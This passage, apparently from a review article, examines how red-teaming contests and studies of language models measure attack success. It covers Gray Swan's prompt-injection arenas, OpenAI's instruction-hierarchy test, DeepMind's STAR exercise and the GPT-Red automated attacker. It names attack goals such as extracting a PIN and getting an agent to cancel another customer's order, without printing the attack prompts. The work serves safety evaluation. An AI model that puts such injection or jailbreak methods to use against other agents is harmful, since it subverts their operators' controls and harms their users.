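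Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that judging each attack once "might lead to unreliable results", and say that several runs per attack would be better but were impractical at this scale. The problem is more serious for claims that depend on a single success than for average success rates, where lucky successes and unlucky failures roughly balance. Some of the 13 scenarios in which contestants beat Opus may rest on an attack that would rarely work again.

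A smaller check would be to rerun only the successes. Rerunning each of the 8,648 ten times would take about 86,000 runs, less than a third of the number of attempts in the contest. This would identify attacks that succeeded by luck, but not those that failed by bad luck.

How well the re-sent attacks worked on other models also varied greatly with the model they had first beaten. The 44 that had beaten Opus succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus, and only 1% worked on Sonnet. The researchers suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses. That is plausible, but the best contestants may have written most of the attacks that beat Opus, and their attacks might work on many models whichever one they started with. Comparing the same person's attacks on strong and weak models would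 help separate these explanations.

### The 2025 agent challenge

Gray Swan had run a much larger contest earlier in 2025, from March 8 to April 6. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. They tried to trigger 44 kinds of forbidden behavior, such as revealing confidential information or misusing a tool. Some attacked the agent directly in conversation and others used indirect prompt injection. The attacks didn't have to stay hidden from the user.

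The company's results page, Gray Swan (2025), divides successes by chats, meaning individual attempts. The rates run from 1.47% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 6.49% for Llama 3.3 70B, and the overall rate is 3.5%. Zou and colleagues divide successes by user sessions and report an overall rate of 12.7%. If both count the same successes, there were about 490,000 sessions, averaging 3.7 attempts each.

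These different denominators make it easy to draw false conclusions about progress. The 2025 paper's 27.1% success rate for indirect prompt injection appears to be per session, while the later arena's overall rate of 3.2% is per attempt, and the later contest also required attackers to hide what they had done. The drop between the two rates therefore doesn't show an eightfold improvement. The near match between the 2025 rate of 12.7% per session and the later arena's 12.8% per submission is a coincidence and doesn't show that nothing had changed.

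On the results page, the top five contestants each had exactly 924 unique breaks (different successes), and Gray Swan ranked them by speed. The tie suggests that they had all reached the maximum. They may have triggered all 44 behaviors on 21 of the 22 models (21 × 44 = 924), or 42 behaviors on all 22 (22 × 42 = 924). As with the perfect scores in the HackerOne and Hack The Box contest, these totals can't show how much the top five differed in skill.

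The top ten contestants, roughly 0.5% of participants, together had 8,955 unique breaks, about 14% of all successes. Success was less concentrated than in the later arena, at least at the very top.

The scoring may have led contestants to spend more time on the stronger models. The main leaderboard counted unique breaks, so someone who had already triggered a behavior on a weak model had more to gain by moving on to a strong one. Consistent with this, contestants made 118,905 attempts on Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning but only 57,382 on the much weaker Llama 3.1 405B. If mostly experts persisted with the strong models, the true differences between models were probably larger than those in the published rates.

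OpenAI's o3 entered late and received only 13,958 attempts, of which 2.50% succeeded. Zou and colleagues caution that its late arrival may have inflated this figure. By then, contestants had practiced for weeks and collected attacks that had worked on other models. GPT-5.1 may have had the same disadvantage in the later arena.

### What changes between editions

Dziemian and colleagues planned to repeat the indirect prompt injection arena regularly, with new scenarios and the latest models each time. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists editions in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and April, June, July and August 2026. A larger contest called IPI Black followed in October. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the contest offered $300,000 in prizes and added new scenarios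 every week until November 2.

The newest results on Gray Swan's tracker come from Hazard Hunt, which ran from November 16 to 27, 2026. Gray Swan doesn't describe it there as an indirect prompt injection contest, so it isn't simply the next edition of the arena.

| | Agent challenge, 2025 | Indirect prompt injection arena | Hazard Hunt, November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models | 22 | 13 | 24 |
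| Lowest success rate per attempt | 1.47%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning | 0.5%, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.3%, GPT-6.1 Terra |
| Highest success rate per attempt | 6.49%, Llama 3.3 70B | 8.5%, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.4%, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL |

The most robust model has a lower rate in each successive contest, and the least robust has a higher one. The tasks, judging, prizes and contestants also changed, and none of the six models in the table appears twice, so this pattern doesn't establish that the best models are improving or that the worst are getting weaker.

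The definition of an attempt may also have changed. The tracker also gives totals for 26 tested models, which may cover more than Hazard Hunt. These totals count each user message as an attempt. Contestants may send several messages in one conversation, so this gives a lower success rate than counting conversations would. Of the 4,508 red teamers included, 1,179 (26%) succeeded at least once.

Even a model that appears in two editions may have different protections in each. The arena in the 2026 paper tested models without separate filters. According to the Beam report, IPI Black tests production agent harnesses, the software that companies use to run a model as an agent. These harnesses can include their own protections. In Reflection's internal tests of several models, adding to the harness a short warning about injected instructions cut the success rate of a fixed attack on Beam from 3.1%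 to 0.3%. A similar change between editions could make a model look much more robust even if the model stayed the same.

More realistic scenarios could also lower success rates. In the arena, the success rate was 2.51% for coding agents and 4.82% for agents using other tools. Dziemian and colleagues suspect the coding rate was lower because they built those scenarios from records of real work, which may resemble the models' safety training. They planned to make the other scenarios more realistic in the same way. If they are right, success rates would fall in the next edition even with the same models and contestants.

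They also planned to balance the number of scenarios of each type. Adding more scenarios with graphical interfaces would probably worsen Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall result, because attacks on it succeeded almost twice as often there as in the other tool-use scenarios.

Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to attack leading models, because testing agents takes more technical skill than testing chatbots did. The best performer in the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. The community's Discord group has stayed at about 15,000 members, but Fredrikson said it would be shrinking if the company didn't work to keep people involved.

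If mostly casual contestants leave, the average skill of those who remain will rise. In the earlier example, increasing the experts' share of attempts from 10% to 50% raised the success rate from 1.9% to 5.5% with no change in the model. Larger prizes could also raise the rate by attracting more professionals. But Gray Swan has added beginner challenges and training certificates, which could bring in more novices and lower the rate. Publishing each contestant's past record and new results under an anonymous number would let outsiders see which effect was stronger.

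## Trials that assigned testers to tasks

In Gray Swan's arenas, contestants decided which models to attack and how long to keep trying, so the success rate of attacks on a model partly depended on who had chosen it. Organizers can avoid this by assigning tasks in advance. OpenAI has assigned testers to particular systems, and Google DeepMind has assigned them the kind of failure to look for.

### OpenAI's instruction-hierarchy test

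Language models often receive conflicting instructions. For example, a company may tell a model to keep a PIN secret, and a user may then try to get it. OpenAI wants its models to resolve such conflicts by following an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the system message first, then the application's developer, then the user, then text from tools. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini on such conflicts and then paid people to attack it.

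The testers were 127 remote workers in the United States, whose education ranged from a high school diploma to a PhD. They attacked the original GPT-5-Mini, the trained version, and the trained version with an output monitor. The monitor was the same model checking its own replies, and an attack failed if the monitor detected the violation. The 19 types of task included getting the model to reveal a PIN or use a banned word. A program judged the replies, so the results didn't depend on anyone's opinion of what was harmful.

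Three systems and 19 task types make 57 combinations, most of which went to 17 workers each. Each worker received ten combinations, so most workers probably attacked all three systems. No worker attacked two systems on the same type of task, which made it harder to reuse an attack that had just worked.

Because the systems shared testers, differences in skill should largely cancel out in the comparison. But Guo and colleagues don't say whether they assigned combinations at random, or how evenly they spread each worker's ten over the systems.

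The pay gave workers a reason to try hard on difficult tasks and not to share successful attacks. If they had shared attacks, the results would have exaggerated what each could do alone. For every worker assigned to a combination, OpenAI added $30 to a bounty, which it divided among those who succeeded. With 17 workers, the bounty was $510. At the average success rates, about six people would share it for the original model and about two for the trained model. If they split it equally, each would get $83 for the original model or $256 for the trained one.

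| System | Tasks | Average attempts per task | Success per task | Success per attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 271 | 32.8 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| Trained model | 265 | 52.4 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| Trained model with monitor | 268 | 43.1 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

The paper gives neither results for individual workers nor confidence intervals. If every task were independent, the 24.5-point drop between the original and trained models would have a margin of error of about 7 points. The results include only about two tasks per worker per system, so even if each worker always did equally well on both, the margin would grow to about 10 points. The drop is much larger than either margin, so the training almost certainly made these attacks harder.

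The evidence for the monitor is weaker. The monitor lowered the success rate by 4.6 points, with a margin of error of 4.9 points before any allowance for clustering. An analysis that used the overlap of testers might narrow this margin, but it would need their individual results. Guo and colleagues also found that the monitor slowed an AI attacker's progress, which is further evidence that it helped.

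Ten tasks for each of 127 workers would make 1,270, but the table covers only 804, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The three systems' totals are nearly equal, so the missing tasks didn't come mainly from one system. But if workers abandoned the tasks they found hardest, all three success rates are too high, perhaps by different amounts.

The tasks also came from the same dataset OpenAI had used to train the model. The workers' attacks were new, but the test can't measure how much the training would help against people with quite different goals.

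### Success per task and per attempt

Success per task is the chance that a worker breaks the system in as many tries as they choose to make. It matters most if attackers can keep trying. Success per attempt is more relevant if a company bans users after a few suspicious messages.

The two measures can also give different estimates of how much a model has improved. Training cut success per task to about a third of its original level and success per attempt to about a quarter. Success per task fell less because workers made 60% more attempts per task against the trained model, which partly offset the lower success rate of each attempt.

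Guo and colleagues take the extra attempts as a sign of greater effort. Some of the increase would have happened anyway, because workers can stop once they succeed and success was rarer against the trained model. A rough calculation can separate the two effects, assuming that every attempt on a system has the same chance of success and that workers stop when they succeed. Under those assumptions, the original model's figures fit workers who give up after about 41 failures. With the same patience, workers would have averaged 39 attempts against the trained model and succeeded on about 9% of tasks. They actually averaged 52 attempts, which suggests that they did persist longer, and succeeded on 11.7% of tasks.

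This calculation is approximate, and the published per-attempt rates don't quite fit its assumptions. Workers succeeded on about 98 tasks in roughly 8,900 attempts against the original model, which would be 1.1%, not the published 1.5%. Workers may sometimes have continued after succeeding, or the researchers may have averaged the rates for individual tasks.

### Crossed designs

In a crossed design, every tester attacks every model. To see why this helps, suppose that a tester's success rate against a model is made up of three parts:

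success rate = model's average + tester's baseline + chance

The baseline is how far the tester is above or below average. Subtracting the same tester's rates against models X and Y gives:

rate against X − rate against Y = X's average − Y's average + chance

The tester's baseline is part of both success rates, so subtracting one rate from the other cancels it. If a novice succeeds 20% of the time against X and 10% against Y, and an expert succeeds 60% and 50% of the time, both find X 10 percentage points easier to attack than Y.

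Crossing also makes the estimate more precise. Suppose that testers' baselines have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and that each tester makes 25 attempts per model, which leaves a chance error of about 10 points in each person's rate. If ten testers attack X and a different ten attack Y, the standard error of the difference is:

√(2 × (20² + 10²) ÷ 10) = 10 points

If the same ten people attack both models, the 20² disappears:

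√(2 × 10² ÷ 10) = 4.5 points

Both designs use 500 attempts, but the crossed design, in which every tester tests every model, needs half as many people. With a separate group for each model, getting the standard error down to 4.5 points would take 50 testers per model.

If the true gap between X and Y varies from tester to tester with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the crossed comparison rises to 5.5 points, which is still much lower than with separate groups.

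Full crossing, in which every tester does every task, is often impractical and would have meant 57 tasks for each of OpenAI's workers. An incomplete design gives each person a share of the tasks and balances the shares. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes one for a study of whether an AI agent helps people reproduce the results of research papers. Five evaluators shared 20 papers, and each took five with the agent and five without. Each paper went to two or three people and appeared at least once in each condition. The researchers chose at random among the assignments that met these rules. Red-team organizers could use the same design to compare models, with models in place of the two conditions.

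### Learning, fatigue and carry-over

A crossed design removes differences between testers, but each tester can change from one task to the next. *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* (Frattini, Fucci and Vegas, 2024) reviewed 67 experiments in which people tried several tools or methods in turn. People might improve with practice or get tired, some orders might work better than others, and what someone did earlier might affect a later result, which is called carry-over. Only about 3% of the experiments included carry-over in their statistical analysis, even though all came from papers that cited a guide explaining how to do it.

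In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, most participants struggled at first but improved markedly after their first success.

Varying the order of the models corrects for practice if practice helps equally whichever model comes first. Suppose X is truly 10 points easier to attack than Y, and practice adds 6 points to testers' scores on their second model. Testers who start with X will score 4 points higher on X than on Y, and those who start with Y will score 16 points higher on X. If half the testers start with each model, the average gap is the correct 10 points.

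Carry-over of specific attacks is harder to correct, because it may be larger in one direction than in the other. In Gray Swan's prompt injection arena, attacks that had beaten the most robust model worked on weaker models far better than the reverse. In the example, suppose that practice on Y, the harder model, adds 12 points against X, while practice on X adds only 2 points against Y. Testers who started with Y would show a gap of 22 points and those who started with X a gap of 8. The average would be 15 instead of the true 10, and recruiting more testers wouldn't correct the error.

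People are quick to reuse attacks they know work. *What Victims Take Away* measured this among players of Tensor Trust. When an attack beat a player, that player used it against somebody else within a week 10.0% of the time, compared with 0.03% for similar attacks that were circulating at the time but that the player hadn't received. Attacks that players had received before first using them accounted for 23.2% of the successful hijacks in the analysis. A player had to notice someone else's attack to copy it, whereas a tester in a crossed design already knows which of their own attacks worked.

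Testers can't unlearn an attack before moving to the next model, whereas researchers in drug trials can wait for one medicine to leave the body before giving the next. Counting only the first model each person attacked would avoid this carry-over, but it would mean comparing separate groups of testers again. OpenAI gave testers a new task type each time, which is a sensible compromise, although a general trick could still work on several types.

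Fatigue may matter too. OpenAI's workers averaged about 270 attempts each. Guo and colleagues don't report the order in which workers attacked the systems, so readers can't check whether one system faced more tired or more practiced testers.

### Assigning the kind of failure

*STAR* describes an exercise that Google DeepMind ran on a single model in January 2024. For each conversation, a program generated instructions telling the tester which rule of the company's safety policy to make the model break, how aggressively to try, and what kind of use to imitate, such as looking up information. For hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also included a randomly chosen target group, defined by race, gender or both. Testers could pick their own topic but had to commit to it before they began.

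The exercise produced 8,360 dialogues, averaging 16 turns each. The paper gives the number of testers as 227 in one place and 286 in another.

These instructions stop testers from raising their success rates by choosing easy goals. They also allow comparisons between groups that few testers might have targeted on their own. The researchers found that the model's treatment of a combination of race and gender was not simply the sum of its treatment of each. For example, the model was more likely to reproduce stereotypes about women of color than about white men. However, the paper doesn't report how many dialogues each tester produced or how often each succeeded, so readers can't tell how much testers with similar instructions differed in skill.

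Two people rated each dialogue on a four-point scale, from the rule being definitely broken to definitely not broken, and explained their reasoning. Medical professionals rated dialogues about medicine, and fact-checkers rated those about public affairs. For attacks on a demographic group, the plan was to use raters from that group. If the two ratings differed by at least two points, an arbitrator read both explanations and added a third rating.

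The arbitrator reads the other raters' arguments before deciding, so the verdict is considered but not independent. Arbitration also leaves the original disagreement in the data. Agreement among all raters was 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to Fleiss's kappa. That is about the level Anthropic's reviewers reached in 2022 when they rated attacks only as successes or failures.

Matching affected the raters more clearly than the attackers. Members of the targeted group were more likely than other raters to judge that the model had broken the hate-speech rule. To test the effect on attackers, the researchers planned for members of the targeted group to make half of the attacks aimed at that group. These testers got the model to break the assigned rule 26% of the time, compared with 29% for outsiders, a difference that could be due to chance.

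The plan called for matched raters, but outsiders rated 38% of the dialogues about hate speech and stereotypes, and the paper doesn't explain why. If they received a different mix of dialogues, that could account for part of the gap between them and the matched raters.

### Testers who are targets of a stereotype

All 20 testers in the participatory stereotype study were students or graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area, a group widely stereotyped as inferior. The researchers wanted to know whether the testers' experience as members of this group would help them find subtle bias, and how the work would burden them.

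Participants said it helped. They based attacks on remarks they had heard or feared hearing, and used their own discomfort as a sign of where to probe further. But no outsiders took part, so the study can't show that participants were better attackers. Participants also judged their own attacks, so the 52 successes in 82 attempts may reflect a stricter standard of harm, as with the matched raters in *STAR*, as well as skill at attacking.

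The results provide little evidence about which models are more biased, because participants chose their own targets and 15 of the 20 attacked only ChatGPT. The small sample also makes the relationships between participants' traits and their results very uncertain. Participants who were more sensitive to bias had more successful attacks, with a correlation of 0.49, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.77.

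The emotional harm was clearer. Participants' distress rose sharply over the 45-minute session, and they came to believe that others regarded their group less favorably, although their personal self-esteem held steady. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five people because of their reactions. The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of being the target from that of reading offensive material in general. Still, these findings are a reason for caution about asking the same people to attack many models in turn. Fourteen of the 20 participants nevertheless said the session was too short.

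### The objection about creativity

Assigning tasks may defeat part of the purpose of red teaming. Chouldechova and colleagues note that red teaming has traditionally been used to find a system's weaknesses, and only more recently to measure success rates. A tester with a fixed list of goals is unlikely to report a danger that nobody thought to list. In OpenAI's test, workers could attack however they liked, but they earned nothing for finding a surprising failure unrelated to the task.

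*STAR* counters that letting testers choose freely doesn't guarantee variety. Testers tend to return to what is familiar or easy, and a bonus for quick results encourages this. Anthropic's 2022 crowdworkers, for example, could choose any goal but never tried to get harmful code.

To support their reply, the researchers compared up to 4,000 dialogues from their exercise with similar samples from Anthropic's 2022 dataset and a public contest at the 2023 DEF CON hacking conference, both of which used more open-ended instructions. Software placed dialogues with similar content near one another on a map and divided them into 20 clusters. The researchers concluded that open-ended instructions had not produced broader coverage.

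Their published counts don't fully support this. The last column below shows how many equal-sized clusters would be as varied as each sample, using the earlier calculation for unequal workers.

| Dataset | Share in its three largest clusters | Equivalent number of equal clusters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2022 | 52% | 8.3 |
| DEF CON, 2023 | 43% | 10.3 |
| STAR, 2024 | 56% | 7.4 |

By this measure, the assigned instructions produced the least variety. But the researchers had deliberately concentrated on hate speech and stereotypes, and within that area the attacks covered most of the chosen groups fairly evenly. The clusters reflect the models' replies as well as the testers' ideas. The largest DEF CON cluster, for example, consisted mostly of refusals and questions about AI training. The comparison is good evidence that instructions can steer testers, but it doesn't show whether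 they make testers less inventive. The same people would need to attack one model under both kinds of instruction to settle that.

Testers can also have considerable freedom in a crossed design. Before releasing GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI asked 25 people with backgrounds in defense, intelligence and security to explore whether it would help plan violent attacks. The testers decided for themselves what to try. Each message went to GPT-5's reasoning version and the older o3 at the same time, and the testers rated which reply was safer without seeing the models' names. Testing both models at once kept practice and fatigue from favoring either one.

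The testers preferred GPT-5's replies 65.1% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 63.7% to 66.5%. This measures relative safety and doesn't show how often either model gave dangerous help. The interval is about as narrow as 4,500 independent ratings would produce, although only 25 people rated the replies. OpenAI says it normalized the ratings by conversation and user but doesn't say how it calculated the interval. If individual testers' preference rates had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a new group of 25 could give a result 4 points higher or lower.

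## Automated attackers and the people who instruct them

*STAR* used a program to write instructions for human testers. In most published methods now, people write the instructions and a program makes the attacks. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 exercises and methods, of which 190 were automated.

Researchers can run an automated attacker a thousand times, but all of those runs still come from one tester. With a single tester, the formula for effective sample size becomes *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*), which can never exceed 1/*r*. If 5% of the variation in single attempts lies between attackers, a million attempts by one attacker contain no more information about attackers in general than 20 independent attempts. Researchers can measure that attacker's success rate extremely precisely, but a different attacker may still get a very different result, as Erdem's four AI attackers did against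 the same server.

### GPT-Red and its human baseline

In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, an AI attacker for internal use. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained it from GPT-5.5. OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red for successful attacks on a group of other models, which were trained at the same time and rewarded for resisting the attacks and finishing their original tasks. The training used about as much computation as the same stage of training for OpenAI's recent production models.

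To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI took scenarios from Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection arena, removed the human-written attacks and had GPT-Red write new ones. The target was GPT-5.1. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and humans in 13%.

The 13% is presumably the average success rate of individual human attacks, and Wallace and colleagues describe the comparison as one of average success rates. It could be the share of scenarios that people broke only if OpenAI used a different selection. Gray Swan's curated set of successful attacks includes 109 against GPT-5.1, with at most nine from each scenario, so contestants together must have beaten GPT-5.1 in at least 13 of the arena's 37 main scenarios, or 35%. GPT-Red's 84% counts the attack it submitted after trying others on the target.

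The human baseline also depends on which attacks OpenAI counted. Only 4% of the attacks in Gray Swan's curated set had originally beaten GPT-5.1. If OpenAI re-sent that set to the model, the baseline would mostly measure how well attacks on other models work on GPT-5.1, which understates what the same people could do if they targeted it directly.

The people were the arena's contestants, and the busiest 50 made most of the attempts, so an average over attempts mostly reflects those 50. GPT-5.1 was added late and received fewer attempts than any other model, and contestants didn't know when they were attacking it. The contestants are a reasonable sample of people who enter contests, but they poorly represent experts paid to spend weeks on one model.

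GPT-Red also had better access than the contestants, who saw the agent's response to each attempt. Its tools could return the target's whole sequence of actions, feedback from automated judges and often the probabilities the target had assigned to its words. The scenarios were new to GPT-Red, but it may have encountered GPT-5.1 before, since OpenAI had trained GPT-Red against a range of past models.

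OpenAI's other results help separate the effect of access from that of skill. When GPT-5.5 wrote a single attack without being able to query the target, it did about as well as the humans. It did much better when it could test its attacks first, and GPT-Red did better still. Part of GPT-Red's lead over people comes from practicing on the target, and part from its training. To measure how much of the lead remains when access is equal, OpenAI could give the arena's best contestants the same number of queries to GPT-5.1 and the same feedback, then count the scenarios each person breaks.

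After practicing on a simulation, GPT-Red also achieved all three of its goals against a real AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, including canceling another customer's order. Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red isn't better than people at everything, since people may think of scenarios and types of attack that it wouldn't.

In an earlier comparison, people did better than the automated attacker. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, ran a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of tests, the participants collectively succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. Pooling hundreds of people against one automated method favors the people, much as comparing GPT-Red's chosen attack with an average human attack favors GPT-Red.

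### When the attacker helps train the target

OpenAI also ran GPT-Red on successive releases, starting with GPT-5.3. GPT-Red's success rate in the arena scenarios fell with each release and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. The attacker was the same each time, so a change in the tester's skill can't explain the decline.

But OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, and earlier releases on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors. The rate below 4% therefore measures how well GPT-5.6 resists an attacker it was trained against. A new attacker that uses different methods might succeed more often. OpenAI reduced this problem in some of its other tests by holding out whole types of task. In those tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks, a much weaker result, although OpenAI had deliberately chosen strong attacks.

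The company also re-sent the arena's human attacks to GPT-5.6, and none worked. Those attacks were months old and aimed at other models. The result doesn't show how well new human testers would do, because they could adapt to GPT-5.6.

### The forecast for human testers

Panfilov and colleagues forecast in 2025 that human red teamers would succeed less often as models improved. Applied to their human tester, with a fixed MMLU-Pro score of 89.8%, the capability-gap formula gives these success rates as the target's score rises:

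| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Predicted human success rate, per request |
| --- | --- |
| 80% | 64% |
| 85% | 49% |
| 89.8% | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 99% | 0.7% |

The last two rows depend heavily on the log-odds scale, on which moving from 95% to 99% is a slightly bigger improvement than moving from 80% to 95%. Above 95%, a model's score depends on a few remaining questions, some of which may be badly written. Those questions seem very unlikely to determine whether a person can jailbreak the model.

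The evidence behind the curve came entirely from AI attackers. The researchers first removed the safety training from 22 open models, since a model that refuses to attack would otherwise look unskilled. Each attacking model scored its own tries, under separate instructions, and used the scores as feedback. Having a better model do the scoring hardly changed the success rate when all 25 tries counted, but it helped in choosing a single best try. Attack success correlated more closely with scores on social-science questions than with scores on science and engineering questions. This fits the idea that attacking a model takes persuasion, but the correlation doesn't prove it.

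Gray Swan's arena offers a rough test of the forecast with real people, although they attempted prompt injections rather than jailbreaks. Dziemian and colleagues compared contestants' success rate against each of the 13 models with that model's score on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. The correlation was −0.31, so contestants tended to do slightly worse against more capable models. But with only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.74 to 0.29, so the result neither confirms nor contradicts the forecast.

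The pattern is clearest within model families. Claude Opus 4.5 was harder to attack than Sonnet 4.5, which was harder than Haiku 4.5. Models of similar ability from different companies differed widely in how hard they were to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA Diamond, but contestants succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini. The estimated cost of a reliable jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold across the four leading models FAR.AI tested, far more than general capability can explain. A developer's safety training and filters seem to matter more than the forecast implies.

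Training on GPT-Red's attacks explains its falling success rate more directly than the formula does, although the formula predicts a similar decline for a fixed attacker. Because GPT-Red started as GPT-5.5, the two probably have similar scores on general tests, so the formula would rate them as equally skilled attackers. But GPT-Red broke far more scenarios. Panfilov and colleagues had warned that their approach might miss attackers trained specifically to attack other models.

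Human testers' abilities aren't fixed either. The experts who found universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's two-stage filter used automated tools, and those tools will improve along with the models. Even if the forecast is right about an unaided person whose skill never changes, it could be wrong about most serious attackers.

### One attacker, 45 sets of instructions

An automated attacker still needs someone to tell it what to do. Feffer and colleagues tested how much these instructions matter, starting with the ones given to human testers in five real exercises run by Anthropic, Meta, the South Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each of the five for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and loss of autonomy) at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets of instructions. The least specific version named only the kind of harm,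 the middle version named a subtype, and the most specific version gave a particular example.

The attacker was always GLM-4.7-Flash, a small open model, using the same method to refine its attacks. It made 100 attacks per set of instructions on each of five open models, or 22,500 in total. After the researchers removed those with failed responses, 20,812 remained. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rated every response from 1 to 10, and a rating of 6 or more counted as a successful attack.

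| Feature of the instructions | Success rate per attack |
| --- | --- |
| Specificity of the harm | Low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Worked examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The researchers analyzed the results with a generalized linear mixed model, which here is a regression for yes-or-no outcomes:

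log-odds of success = specificity + length + examples + definitions + baselines for the harm, the source exercise and the target

The three baselines are random intercepts, like the one for each worker in Anthropic's 2022 analysis. All four features had statistically significant effects. The evidence was strongest for length and weakest for definitions (*p* = 0.042).

The effect of making the instructions more specific depended on the type of harm. The success rate fell steadily for physical harm (from 14.6% to 12.5%) and loss of autonomy (from 19.2% to 15.3%). For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%. Against GLM-5.2, the largest target, the success rate for physical harm dropped from 13.9% to about 5% as soon as the instructions named a subtype. The researchers suggest that naming a severe harm can trigger refusals in a well-guarded model. An organizer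 who asks for a specific harm may therefore get a lower success rate than one who asks for harm in general, even with the same attacker and target.

The result for length is less clear. Long instructions had the highest raw success rate, but short ones did best after the regression adjusted for the other differences. Medium-length instructions did worst either way. The researchers suggest that short instructions let the attacker use its existing knowledge, while long ones give it enough material to work with. They didn't assign lengths directly, so other differences in wording could also explain the results.

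### How much the instructions matter

The number of attacks makes the results for examples and definitions look stronger than they are. Both features came with the original exercise, so the nine versions of an exercise's instructions either all had examples or all lacked them. The published rates imply that about two of the five exercises used examples. If examples had no effect, those two would still have a one in ten chance of being the two most successful, so even that result alone would be fairly weak evidence that examples caused the difference.

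Feffer and colleagues also used the baselines to compare the influence of the instructions with that of the target. The odds of success typically differed by a factor of 1.31 between targets, 1.24 between kinds of harm, and 1.16 between source exercises. Increases of these sizes would raise a success rate of 17% to about 21%, 20% and 19%, respectively. The figure for source exercises excludes any effect of examples and definitions, which the regression counts separately. They conclude that instruction choices accounted for nearly as much variation as the choice of target.

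That conclusion probably doesn't extend to leading models in general. The five targets were three Mistral models and two GLM models, and one of the GLM models was also the attacker. Success rates in Gray Swan's arena differed 17-fold between the weakest and strongest models, so the target would have mattered more in a more varied set. The estimates are also rough because they come from only five targets, five exercises and three kinds of harm. A standard deviation estimated from five groups can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

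The researchers repeated the experiment with a leading commercial model, which they don't name. As the attacker, it rewrote the instructions and made 22,500 new attacks, and it succeeded more often than GLM-4.7-Flash. As a target, it was harder to attack than the open models. The main patterns held in both cases, so they don't seem to be specific to one small attacker. But the replication used the same five source exercises, so it can't show whether examples and definitions would have the same effects elsewhere.

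No people took part in the experiment, which is the largest gap in the evidence. The original instructions were for human testers, who may skim them, ask the organizers questions or ignore them once they find something that works. A model might follow examples more closely than a person would. It can also refuse to write attacks, as GLM-4.7-Flash did until the researchers turned off its reasoning. The experiment is good evidence that instructions can change an AI attacker's results, but the size of the effect on people is unknown.

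### How a trained attacker's attacks grow alike

Training an attacker adds another source of variation, because two training runs can produce different testers. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) studied how a small open model's attacks changed over 24 rounds of training. In each round, the model wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful goals and was rewarded only for success, not for variety.

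Tava measured variety by converting each attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averaging the distances between attacks on the same goal:

diversity retained = average distance now ÷ average distance before training

Tava trained the attacker once under each of three conditions. In the first, the target also learned to resist successful attacks. In the second, the target never changed. The third was like the first, but the attacker learned at half the rate.

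| | Target also trains | Target fixed | Slower attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diversity retained, round 12 | 89.1% | 49.6% | 99.5% |
| Diversity retained, round 24 | 55.2% | 51.9% | 70.5% |
| Successful attacks, round 12 | 50.0% | 61.1% | 16.3% |
| Successful attacks, round 24 | 83.7% | 67.3% | 53.4% |

Before training, 4.3% of attacks succeeded. By the end of training, the attacker succeeded far more often under every condition, but its attacks had become much more alike. When the target kept adapting, this took longer but still happened. Under the first condition, more than 80% of attacks in the last few rounds began with the same four words. The attacks also grew longer, which explains some of the measured drop in diversity, but diversity still fell after Tava adjusted for length.

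The likely cause is the reward, because an attacker that learns only from success will tend to repeat what worked. Successful attacks were more alike than the full set from the start, and new attacks that resembled earlier successes worked about 13 percentage points more often than others. Tava didn't test this explanation by changing the reward, so it is plausible but not established.

A narrow automated attacker can have a high success rate and still be a poor way to look for weaknesses, because it mostly tests a single idea. The crowdworkers in Anthropic's 2022 exercise who kept resubmitting one template had the same limitation.

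OpenAI ran into this problem in early experiments with a single target, where the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues found that training it against many different targets helped. In one test with nine targets, attacks that worked on one often failed on others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each target's weaknesses. They also report that GPT-Red's attacks are diverse, but they judged this by reading the attacks and give no measure like Tava's.

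### Repeating a training run

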